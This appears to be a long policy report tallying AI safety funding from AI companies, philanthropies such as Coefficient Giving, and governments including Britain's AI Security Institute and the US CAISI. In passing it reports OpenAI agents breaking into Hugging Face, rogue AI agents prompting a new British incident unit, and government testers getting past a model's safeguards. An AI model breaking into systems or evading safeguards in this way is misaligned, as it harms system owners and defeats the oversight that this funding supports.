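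Critics reply that outsiders have to take most of this on trust. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown policy centre whose main early funder was Open Philanthropy, found that public evidence on how far AI is automating AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal the training code, size or training time of several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Companies can also decide which safety results to publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers its author knows at Google DeepMind seem to have more trouble getting resources or permission to publish. This is hearsay from a few people, but outsiders have no better way to test it.

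Both sides can be right, since a company may do a lot of useful research that outsiders can't verify. Outside access is beginning to improve. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. These assessments don't audit spending. Anthropic's plan comes closer, because the company wants outside evaluators working inside it to monitor measures such as how it divides its computing power. Until those evaluators report, officials should record company spending as a range and mark it as unaudited.

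### Support for outside researchers

Companies also pay for research that others carry out, and these sums are public. The largest recent pledge comes from Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models. In October 2026 it promised $250 million over five years for AI safety research in Britain. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that Nvidia will provide computing capacity, not grants. It will go to BOLD, a project led by Oxford; SOFAIR, led by University College London; and Imperial College. Researchers will study the safety of AI agents, the security of open models and defences against real-world threats.

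At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour per chip, $50 million buys 20 million hours, or about 2,300 chips running all year, which is a lot for university groups. But the $50 million is a valuation of the support, and Nvidia's actual cost may differ. British cloud companies are to supply the capacity, but as of mid-October Nvidia hadn't settled which companies or on what terms. Nvidia also named five British startups it plans to invest in, including one that works on quantum error correction and another on models of biomolecules, but those investments don't belong in a total for safety research.

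| Support | Sum | Period | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's pledge to British research | $250 million | Five years, announced October 2026 | Computing capacity |
| Call for research on multi-agent safety, backed by Google DeepMind and others | $10 million | One call | Project funding |
| AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | More than $10 million at launch | Announced October 2023, with no annual sum | Grants |
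| OpenAI's Superalignment grants | $10 million | Announced December 2023 | Grants |
| First group of Anthropic Fellows | Up to about $1.7 million (calculated) | Six months | Stipends and research costs |

Multi-agent safety deals with the dangers of many AI systems interacting, such as agents that collude or spread one another's errors. The $10 million is the total from all the call's backers, so it can't all be counted as Google DeepMind's spending. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund, but philanthropic donors contributed to the initial sum, and their share should count as philanthropy. So should gifts from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's founders.

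The fellowship figure is an estimate based on the terms Anthropic announced in late 2024. The company planned to take 10 to 15 people for six months, pay each $2,100 a week and provide each with about $10,000 a month for computing and other research costs, for a total of about $115,000 a person. Fellowships cost little compared with the other entries, but unlike Nvidia's pledge, they pay for people's time.

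The four smaller entries total about $32 million over several years, which is less than the value of one average year of Nvidia's pledge. Company support for outside research now seems to consist mostly of computing, though this list is incomplete and companies also give outsiders free use of their models.

### The comparison with capital spending

People often compare sums like these with what technology companies spend on data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after the companies' first-quarter results. Nvidia's $50 million a year is about one dollar for every $14,500 of that.

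The ratio is correct but exaggerates the gap. It compares outside support from one company with the combined investment of four others, and leaves out the safety research that companies do themselves. Capital spending buys buildings and chips that companies will use for years, while most research spending covers a single year's work. Much of the new capacity runs search engines, advertising and other firms' software rather than being used to develop frontier models. According to Epoch AI's analysis, frontier labs don't use most AI computing.

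Adding the AI companies' own commitments to the $725 billion total would make it less accurate. The Indian Express cites a count of up to $807 billion in Anthropic's agreements for computing, chips and data centres, but these cover about a decade and some are conditional. They also include at least $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon, whose data centres are already counted in the total.

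A fairer comparison uses one company, one resource and one period. In one week in July, Anthropic used 6% of its research computing for safety and 94% for everything else. If all computing cost the same, it spent about $16 on other research for every $1 on safety, though some of that other research also made Claude safer.

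## What philanthropic funders give

Philanthropic funders committed roughly $500 million to AI safety in 2025 and could commit about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals include training programmes, policy work and advocacy as well as research. Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

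| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the figures cover | Quality of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Commitments to technical safety, security and field-building | Its own; 2026 is a forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $50–60 million | About $350 million | All catastrophic risks in 2025, AI alone in 2026 | 2026 extrapolates from half a year |
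| OpenAI Foundation | None known | About $250 million | "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity | A guess based on its overall pledge |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million | May include animal welfare and other causes | Unofficial for 2025, a plan for 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | Mostly risks from AI | Published grants for 2025, an announced range for 2026 |
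| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | About $20 million | Mostly academic research | Announced for 2025, an estimate for 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | Not yet open | About $20 million | First round of grants | A plan |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $10 million | About $10 million | Yearly average of $30 million raised over three years | Weak, since it has not reported its spending |
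| Manifund, BlueDot Impact and the Long-Term Future Fund | About $9 million | About $13 million | Small grants | Rough |

Some money appears twice. For example, Coefficient has given to BlueDot, and Dustin Moskovitz is helping to pay for Lightcone Commons. The overlap is small compared with the totals.

Coefficient's figures are the most reliable, though they count commitments, not payments. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025, and several of its large grants this year run for two or three years. A tally of two of its public funds gives a higher total for 2025, about $400 million, probably because those funds also support work outside the three categories in the table.

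The forecast of $1 billion for AI safety in 2026 is hard to reconcile with the organisation's overall giving. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion to all causes this year. About half of that was for global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The $1 billion for those charities, $1 billion for AI safety and $150 million for biosecurity add up to $2.15 billion, before any money for farm animals. The AI forecast appears to be slightly newer, and it counts commitments, while the $2 billion may count payments.

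Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, so its figures count money that it directed but others gave. It put its 2025 total at over $50 million, though one of its staff has said over $60 million. Its running total for AI risk rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Doubling that $177 million increase gives an estimate of about $350 million for all of 2026, but this would be a poor forecast if much of the increase came from a single very large gift in the spring.

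The OpenAI Foundation's giving to AI safety is the hardest to estimate. The foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and in March it promised at least $1 billion for 2026 across all its causes, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). An earlier promise of $25 billion had no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The $250 million in the table is based on an outsider's guess that a quarter of the 2026 pledge will go to AI safety. The foundation's resilience programme also covers biological threats and young people's use of AI.

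The foundation's past grants are little help in predicting what it will do. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million, including $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley. Its 2025 grants went to community organisations, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists another $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that work on local services, the arts and journalism. Neither the 2025 grants nor the $50 million should be counted as funding for safety research.

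Without the 2026 figures for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, the total would fall from $1.8 billion to about $1.2 billion, still more than twice the 2025 total. The growth comes from a few large funders, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund has given roughly the same amount each year since 2023.

### How the money reaches researchers

Funders usually initiate the largest grants. Coefficient Giving's staff find most of their grantees themselves. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also seeks out its own and doesn't answer most unsolicited proposals. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. When the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman proposed an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million 12 days after the first conversation.

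Longview designs a giving strategy and recommends grants for each major donor, and it also pools some donors' money. Between December 2024 and September 2025, a private pool described in Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* raised $20 million and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations. Those organisations did advocacy and communications as well as research, so an official can't count all of Longview's total as research money.

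Researchers without such contacts have to rely on open calls, grant rounds and regranting. In regranting, a fund gives budgets to individuals who choose the recipients on their own judgement.

| Route | Example | Size | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited grant | Coefficient Giving | Up to $160 million | 12 days and six weeks in two recent cases |
| Standing open call | Coefficient Giving's career and training grants | Varies | Up to six weeks for individuals, three months for programmes |
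| Research call | Schmidt Sciences | About $370,000 on average (calculated) | No figure |
| Annual round | Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $390,000 on average (calculated) | Several months |
| Quarterly round | Lightcone Commons | No figure yet | Two months after the deadline |
| Regranting | Manifund | About $26,000 on average (calculated) | As little as a few days |
| Small-grants fund | Long-Term Future Fund | $5,000 to $200,000 | Possible delays during a change of leadership |

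The Survival and Flourishing Fund also makes faster grants, typically up to $400,000, for people who can't wait for the annual round. A well-connected research leader may therefore get $10 million sooner than a newcomer gets $200,000.

### The Resolution grant

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a nonprofit led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. Pirate Wires (2026) dates Resolution's founding to June 2026. Resolution will receive $108 million unconditionally and up to $52 million more, depending on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. A list of funding commitments should show the $52 million separately because Coefficient may never pay it.

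The grant pays for researchers, computing and the use of AI models. Resolution wants its staff to develop mathematical theories of alignment, using AI systems for part of the reasoning, and to test the ideas in small and medium-sized experiments. It argues that frontier models have recently become good enough to help with theory. Theoretical results can also be checked more reliably than many experimental ones, because a mathematician can verify a proof, whereas a higher test score may only mean that a model has learned the test. Resolution will pay well above the norm for universities and nonprofits, though it won't match the equity that frontier developers offer. A small part of the grant will go to other researchers and to services the field shares.

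The whole $160 million is slightly more than all the other funders in the first table combined gave in 2025. Resolution's announcement doesn't give a period, but if the money were spread over four years, the unconditional part would come to $27 million a year. If each researcher cost $600,000 a year including computing, that would support 45 people, about 7% of the 604 technical researchers McAleese counted in the field in 2025.

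Resolution hopes to put its kind of research on a more equal footing with frontier developers, but it will remain far behind in computing. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill averaged about $49 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the full grant would cover a little over three days of that spending. But Resolution doesn't plan any large training runs, and the gap matters less for theory than it would for a laboratory that had to train its own frontier models.

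The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. It also left Resolution with only one funder at first. Resolution plans to seek money from others once it has results, and until then a change of priorities at Coefficient could leave it without funding.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit laboratory founded in 2022, instead draws on several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments during 2025 from five main funders: Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and the policy centre CSET. The laboratory planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, open a technical governance team, and support over 20 fellows annually. It expects that having several funders will help it stay independent and survive changes in any one funder's plans.

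FAR.AI's announcement doesn't say how much each of its five funders gave, so it is unclear how well FAR.AI is protected against losing one. If Coefficient supplied $25 million of the $30 million, losing the other four would hurt much less than losing Coefficient. The five are also less independent of one another than they look, since Open Philanthropy paid to found CSET and philanthropic donors helped to start the AI Safety Fund. That fund's grants are fairly small. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing just over $5 million.

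### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026, after selling $81.3 billion of shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. At the offer price of $83, their roughly 1.69 billion shares were worth $140 billion and the pledge $112 billion, which is the figure in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* gives about $150 billion, which implies a share price of around $111.

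The pledge is voluntary, and the founders can revoke it. World Journal reports that they haven't fixed dates or recipients and may use private foundations or donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund holds money that a donor has given away but not yet directed to a charity. A founder could therefore fulfill the pledge years before any researcher receives money.

Employees and the company have made other promises. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which retells a TechCrunch report, gives these estimates:

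| Source | Estimated value | What is known about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion at the offer price | No recipients or dates |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | About $80 billion | First commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers |
| Employees' pledges | About $23 billion | Employees choose the charities |
| Company contributions matching those pledges | About $53 billion | Follow the employees' choices |

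The first row comes from KSL, and the other three use a later share price of about $95. Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund and has ruled out using it for political donations or lobbying, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*.

Nobody has published how much of this will go to safety research. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that safety groups and organisations linked to effective altruism will benefit. But global health and animal welfare charities expect a share too, and at least one co-founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so the listing will have little effect on grants made in 2026.

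In a widely used projection, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the future philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. If they spent 10% a year, they would give $37 billion annually. If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $370 million a year, about what Coefficient committed in 2025. At 5%, it would receive $1.85 billion, roughly the combined 2026 total for all the funders in the first table. The amount therefore depends mostly on the percentage that goes to AI safety, which no one knows, but also on share prices.

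### Whether Anthropic's leaders fund the field

Five days after the listing, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* claimed that Anthropic's leadership built most of the AI safety field and "is roughly its sole funder". The newsletter gives no figures for this, and the centre, a nonprofit, had just organised a public statement against Anthropic.

The known funding contradicts that claim. Coefficient made about 70% of the commitments for 2025, and most of its money comes from the Facebook fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that other donors provided just over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025. Even if Anthropic's leaders had supplied all of that $200 million, Coefficient had spent it only on AI safety, and the same people had supplied every dollar that Longview directed,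 they would have paid for about half of the field's philanthropic funding that year. The real share was almost certainly much lower, since both organisations serve various donors and causes.

A weaker version of the claim is true. The people behind the field's longest-standing large funders have had a financial interest in a company that their grantees study. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were both early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but the nonprofit's name is not public. If Anthropic's founders keep their pledge and favour AI safety, the Center for AI Safety's description could become accurate within a few years.

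### Independence

The Center for AI Safety argues that researchers hold back from criticising Anthropic because they fear losing grants or jobs. It points to how little safety organisations have criticised the company. This is weak evidence because, as its newsletter acknowledges, many researchers may think Anthropic is more responsible than its competitors. The centre's own campaign also shows that harsh criticism is possible. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* names several prominent signatories, including two Nobel laureates, though a physics laureate risks less by signing than a young researcher whose salary depends on the next grant.

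Another problem, according to TNW, is that if more of the money for outside scrutiny of AI companies comes from shares in those companies, a fall in share prices will shrink the budget, possibly just when the companies' problems make scrutiny more urgent. One example of such work came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to examine the incident. One was Redwood Research, which had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient the previous November.

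Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rejects the idea that his organisation is "the Anthropic Foundation". He told Smith that Coefficient doesn't have the same personal stake in the rivalry between AI companies that others have. He also argued that Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, that governments move too slowly to build this expertise in time, and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. These are good reasons for philanthropy to pay for outside scrutiny, but the worry about share prices remains. Moving the Anthropic stake to a nonprofit doesn't remove it, since the nonprofit will have less to give if the shares fall.

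Long grants help with this. Coefficient has promised Redwood more than $70 million over the next two years and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Both groups could keep working through a short market crash, as long as Coefficient paid what it had promised. More donors would help too, but small donors can't replace large ones. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which is now being closed, collected money from more than 2,000 people and granted just over $3.5 million in four years, about 2% of the Resolution grant.

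### Research and countries with little philanthropic money

The funders in the first table mostly want to prevent catastrophes, and Coefficient has a team that plans for AI transforming the world within a few years. These priorities favour projects that can start and grow quickly over a university group that needs ten years of steady support. The only programme in the table aimed mainly at academics, run by Schmidt Sciences, accounts for about 1% of expected giving in 2026.

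Other foundations pay for work on AI's effects on society. Almeida (2026) reports that ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, have promised $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, a programme meant to give civil society a say in how AI changes American life. Funders worried about catastrophe may find technical studies of everyday failures in deployed products too ordinary, while those interested in social effects may find them too technical. That would fit the finding in *Whose Safety?* that few safety papers use audits or data from deployed systems.

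Newcomers have fewer small grants available to them. The Long-Term Future Fund used to give about $6 million a year, but it has published no grant reports since early 2024 and now probably gives about half as much. BlueDot's new programme, at around $4 million, would roughly make up the difference. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports just over $1 million in grants for those six months.

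The table doesn't break down the totals by country, so the evidence on geography is indirect. The main funders and most of the large grantees are in North America and Europe. ETO's broad count includes many authors in China, but McAleese's count includes hardly any specialised safety groups there. Some of those authors may have government or university funding, and political barriers would make it hard for an American foundation to fund more work there.

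Low- and middle-income countries have few safety organisations for a foundation to support. FAR.AI plans workshops in Asia and the Global South, which could help researchers there make contacts but won't pay their salaries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient call worth $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, with particular attention to low- and middle-income countries. Even $30 million is less than a fifth of the Resolution grant. The call also covers policy and efforts to ensure people benefit from AI, so safety research will get only part of the money.

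## What governments spend

Britain publishes an annual figure for its AI Security Institute, which was £69 million (about $92 million) for research and development in 2025–26. Coefficient Giving committed almost four times as much to AI safety in 2025. The United States spends billions of dollars a year on AI research, but its totals don't show how much goes to safety. Several other governments have announced safety institutes with much smaller sums.

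Government announcements often put four kinds of spending under one heading.

| Purpose | What the money buys | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | New ways to make AI systems safer | British grants of up to £200,000 for outside researchers |
| Testing | Evaluations of particular models | A US check of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release |
| Standards | Agreed methods for measuring and managing risks | US guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models |
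| Protection | Defences against people who use AI to do harm, or against rogue AI systems | A British centre that looks for weaknesses in computer networks |

Some work fits two rows. For example, developing a test that a model can't recognise as a test is research, but running it on later models is testing. Protection is the easiest row to misread, because a centre that finds security holes in a hospital's network may stop an AI-assisted hacker without making any AI system safer. The Singapore Consensus counts some protective work as safety research, so an official who follows it should list that work on a separate line.

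### Britain's AI Security Institute

The institute grew out of the taskforce for which the government announced £100 million in 2023. Later budget documents don't show how quickly the money was spent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's budget memorandum, *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, records no research spending by the institute in 2024–25, on the grounds that the institute was set up at the start of 2025–26. But the institute had already been running for more than a year by then, and it probably had no budget line of its own until the financial year began in April 2025. The memorandum's table makes the institute's budget appear to have grown from nothing.

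DSIT first planned to spend £66 million in 2025–26, then raised the figure to £69 million, about 0.5% of its £13.6 billion research and development budget. The memorandum describes these numbers as background, not firm spending commitments, and they exclude any costs outside research and development.

The next settlement lowered the institute's average annual funding. DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, published in October 2025, gave the institute £240 million for the period ending in 2029–30. The department's annual report, DSIT (2026), places that sum within the four-year budget that began in April 2026. The average is £60 million a year, 13% less than in 2025–26 even before inflation. The annual report's description of this as "continued investment" is accurate but obscures the fall.

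In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million. That is half as much again as the four-year settlement, and almost exactly the value of Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution. The annual budget depends heavily on the period the £120 million covers, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't give one, and neither do Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury document does give a period for a smaller item, £23 million over three years for research on AI's economic effects.

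| If the £120 million covers | The institute's budget in those years | Compared with 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| One year, 2027–28 | £180 million | 161% more |
| Three years, 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £100 million a year | 45% more |
| Four years, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £90 million a year | 30% more |

These figures assume the government spreads the original £240 million evenly. Three years is a guess, though a reasonable one, since the current settlement has three years left after 2026–27.

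In its July 2026 annual report, DSIT said the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute had also secured access agreements with the major frontier developers and released Inspect, a free software platform that other organisations use for their own evaluations. Divided among 100 technical staff, £69 million comes to £690,000 each, but the money also has to cover computing, grants and other staff.

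The AI Security Institute's budget will be harder to follow from now on. Computer Weekly reported that in July 2026 ministers announced the institute would move from DSIT to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of university research, would join a new business and science department. The institute now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office. An official who looks only at DSIT's accounts may wrongly conclude that its funding has ended.

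The institute's purpose has also shifted. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that replacing "Safety" with "Security" in its name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute still worked on alignment after the change. In a June 2026 debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government told Parliament that the institute was "looking closely at the question of alignment" as well as testing models.

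Part of the budget goes to researchers outside the institute. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme that offers up to £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25 projects. The institute also leads the Alignment Project, an international grant programme. But the published budget is a single sum, so outsiders can't tell how much of the £69 million went to research and how much to testing new models.

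### The British package of October 2026

The extra money for the institute came in a package that Reuters put at around £600 million ($800 million). The listed cash items add up to £621 million, and the institute's £120 million is 19% of that. The rest includes money for robotics companies, chip design and local AI projects. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, classes just over £415 million of the package as AI security.

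| Item | Sum | Share of £415 million | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | 29% | Testing and research |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | 24% | Protection |
| Monitoring of biological threats and medical countermeasures | £65 million | 16% | Protection |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | 17% | Protection |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | 14% | Protection |

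About 71% of the money, or £295 million, therefore goes to biosecurity and cyber defence. HM Treasury says the Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats. That could be valuable in an outbreak unrelated to AI, but it won't help detect whether a model is deceiving its users. The Cyber Shield will use AI agents to improve the country's defences, with £25 million set aside for British companies working on AI and cyber security. These companies may produce research, but mostly on defending networks.

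OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the lab's cash budget. The credits don't count as government spending because they are in-kind support from companies.

The Budget itself, on 28 October, included two further items. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, and £154 million to strengthen cyber defences. The unit may produce evidence that safety researchers need, because few outsiders can examine such incidents, but its main job is to respond to them. The £154 million may include some or all of the £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

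AI assurance gets less definite support. The package puts more money into a scheme that pays British companies to develop solutions to public problems, including in AI assurance, health care and AI security. HM Treasury put the scheme's funding at £60 million before the Budget, and techUK put it at £80 million afterwards. Neither breaks the sum down by subject, and techUK notes that the government's roadmap for independent AI assurance has no funding line of its own.

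In April 2026, the UK Government (2026) also announced £90 million over three years for cyber resilience, including help for small businesses. Adding this to the October package would give a larger total for AI security, but the money does not go towards making AI safer.

### The United States

The US federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended doubling this spending every year to reach $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in 2026. Spending in 2025 was about a fifth of that year's target and about two years behind the schedule, which implied $4 billion for 2023.

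This gap is a poor measure of any shortage of safety research. The $3.3 billion covers all kinds of AI research, from medical imaging to weather prediction, and the commission wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. If Congress had provided the full $16 billion and agencies had spent it on faster chips and better models, safety would have become a smaller share of the total.

The main federal body for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and renamed it in June 2025. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes its early work. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before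 release. In November 2024, it published a test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Its testers got past the safeguards with methods anyone could find online. A test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

The institute also organised a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other groups to develop guidelines, and NIST drafted advice on how developers can prevent misuse of their models. All of this is testing and standards work, which can reveal that a safeguard fails but mostly leaves finding one that works to others.

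Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute in its fiscal 2024 spending law. That ceiling is more than two years old, so it isn't a reliable guide to CAISI's present budget or staff. Officials who need current figures can ask NIST for the centre's spending plan and headcount, since NIST's overall appropriation doesn't show what the centre receives.

The institute was still temporary when Brookings wrote about it in March 2025, as no law had made it permanent. Members of Congress had tried to establish and fund it through an appropriations bill in 2024. A temporary body finds it harder to promise a researcher a five-year post, or to compete with companies that can hire permanently, whatever its budget for the year.

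### Safety research at the National Science Foundation

American universities get much of their public money for computer science from the National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF had not published an overview of its spending on trustworthy AI, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated it from individual grants for fiscal years 2018 to 2022.

The analysts searched the NSF's database for awards by its computing directorate that contained terms such as "machine learning". This broad search returned about 1,000 grants for each year, many of them unrelated to AI. The analysts drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts of all 500, removed those unrelated to AI, and sorted the rest by main research aim. The shares below are of grant money, not of the number of grants.

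| Main aim of the grant | Share of AI grant money |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% |
| Interpretability | About 2% |
| Fairness | About 2% |
| Privacy | From less than 1% in 2018 to about 5% or 6% in 2022 |
| All four together | About 10–15% in most years |

Including grants that had one of these subjects as a secondary aim raises the total to about 18%. The combined share showed no clear trend over the five years, even though government strategies had come to emphasize trustworthy AI more.

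The Federation of American Scientists also reports that dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI received around $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million the NSF spent on AI. That is 2.5%, much less than the 10–15% in the sample. About four fifths of the funding for relevant research therefore came through ordinary grants, from programmes that didn't have safety or trustworthiness in their titles.

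If 6% of the $800 million went to robustness and 2% to interpretability, they would receive $48 million and $16 million a year. These figures are rough because the percentages cover only the computing directorate, while the $800 million covers the whole foundation. The sample is also small. If half of the 100 grants from one year were unrelated to AI, a 2% share would be a single grant of average size. The analysts also advise caution because many grants could have fit more than one category.

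A bigger problem is that the sample is too old to show what the NSF spends on the safety of today's models. Its last grants date from September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A project that trained an image classifier to handle foggy images would have counted as robustness research. That work is useful, but it is very different from working out how to supervise an AI agent that can write its own software.

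The NSF's most direct funding for AI safety research was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program that supported research on how to show that systems that learn from data will stay within safe limits. Its grants for 2023 and 2024 came to $20 million, of which Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. The remaining $15 million was public money, which works out to $7.5 million a year, or about 1% of the NSF's annual AI spending. The first awards, in October 2023, totaled $10.9 million, and the deadline for the second round was in January 2024.

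The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a new programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA together with CAISI and the NSF. The plan set no budget for it. If agencies follow the recommendation, DARPA, which runs projects for national security, would take over the lead from the NSF, which mostly supports university research, and different researchers may apply.

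### Other governments

The sums below come from official announcements, and some are two years old or more. Later budgets may have changed them.

The European Union spends over €1 billion a year on AI through its two main programmes for research and digital technology, but that covers every kind of AI work. Its AI Office is mainly a regulator, enforcing the EU's rules on general-purpose models. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help the office assess risks such as cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The contracts will pay for testing rather than long research programmes, though the office may get more out of €9 million than a university could because it can demand information from developers.

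Canada's 2024 budget promised C$50 million over five years for a safety institute, which opened that November. That averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of what the British institute had in 2025–26. The Canadian institute gives research a more visible place than most of its counterparts. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs a programme for academics, and the National Research Council works on the government's own priorities.

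In 2022, Singapore announced S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, and in 2024 it also made the centre its AI safety institute. The S$50 million also covers research on privacy and secure data sharing, so only part of it counts as AI safety funding. Australia announced its own institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million to monitor and test new AI systems and advise the government on their risks.

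In March 2024 India's government approved about ₹104 billion over five years for its IndiaAI Mission, mostly for computing power, start-ups and other ways of developing the industry. About ₹205 million, or 0.2%, was for safe and trusted AI. This money supports projects on subjects such as reducing bias and removing unwanted information from trained models. India later announced a safety institute that works through a network of universities and other partners.

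Japan and South Korea both placed their AI safety institutes inside larger public bodies. Japan's opened in February 2024 at the Information-technology Promotion Agency and has published guides to evaluating AI systems and testing them with simulated attacks. South Korea's opened that November at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Each parent body's budget also pays for much unrelated work, so an official would need its internal accounts to find out what the institute spends.

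China took a different approach. The China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in early 2025, links existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies instead of replacing them. Its own budget, whatever its size, would therefore not include most of the money spent on its members' research. Public universities and science agencies probably paid for many of the Chinese safety articles in ETO's count, so it would be a serious mistake to assume that China spends nothing on safety.

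### Testing and research

The table lists the main public sums. Adding them would be misleading, because they cover different years and purposes, and the figure for all American AI research would dominate the total.

| Government | What the money is for | Sum | Period | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | £69 million | 2025–26 | Testing and research |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, core settlement | £240 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Testing and research |
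| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, addition of October 2026 | £120 million | Not stated | Testing and research |
| United Kingdom | Biosecurity and cyber defence in the same package | £295 million | Not stated | Protection |
| United States | All non-defence AI research | About $3.3 billion | Fiscal 2025 | All AI research |
| United States | AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2024 | Testing and standards |
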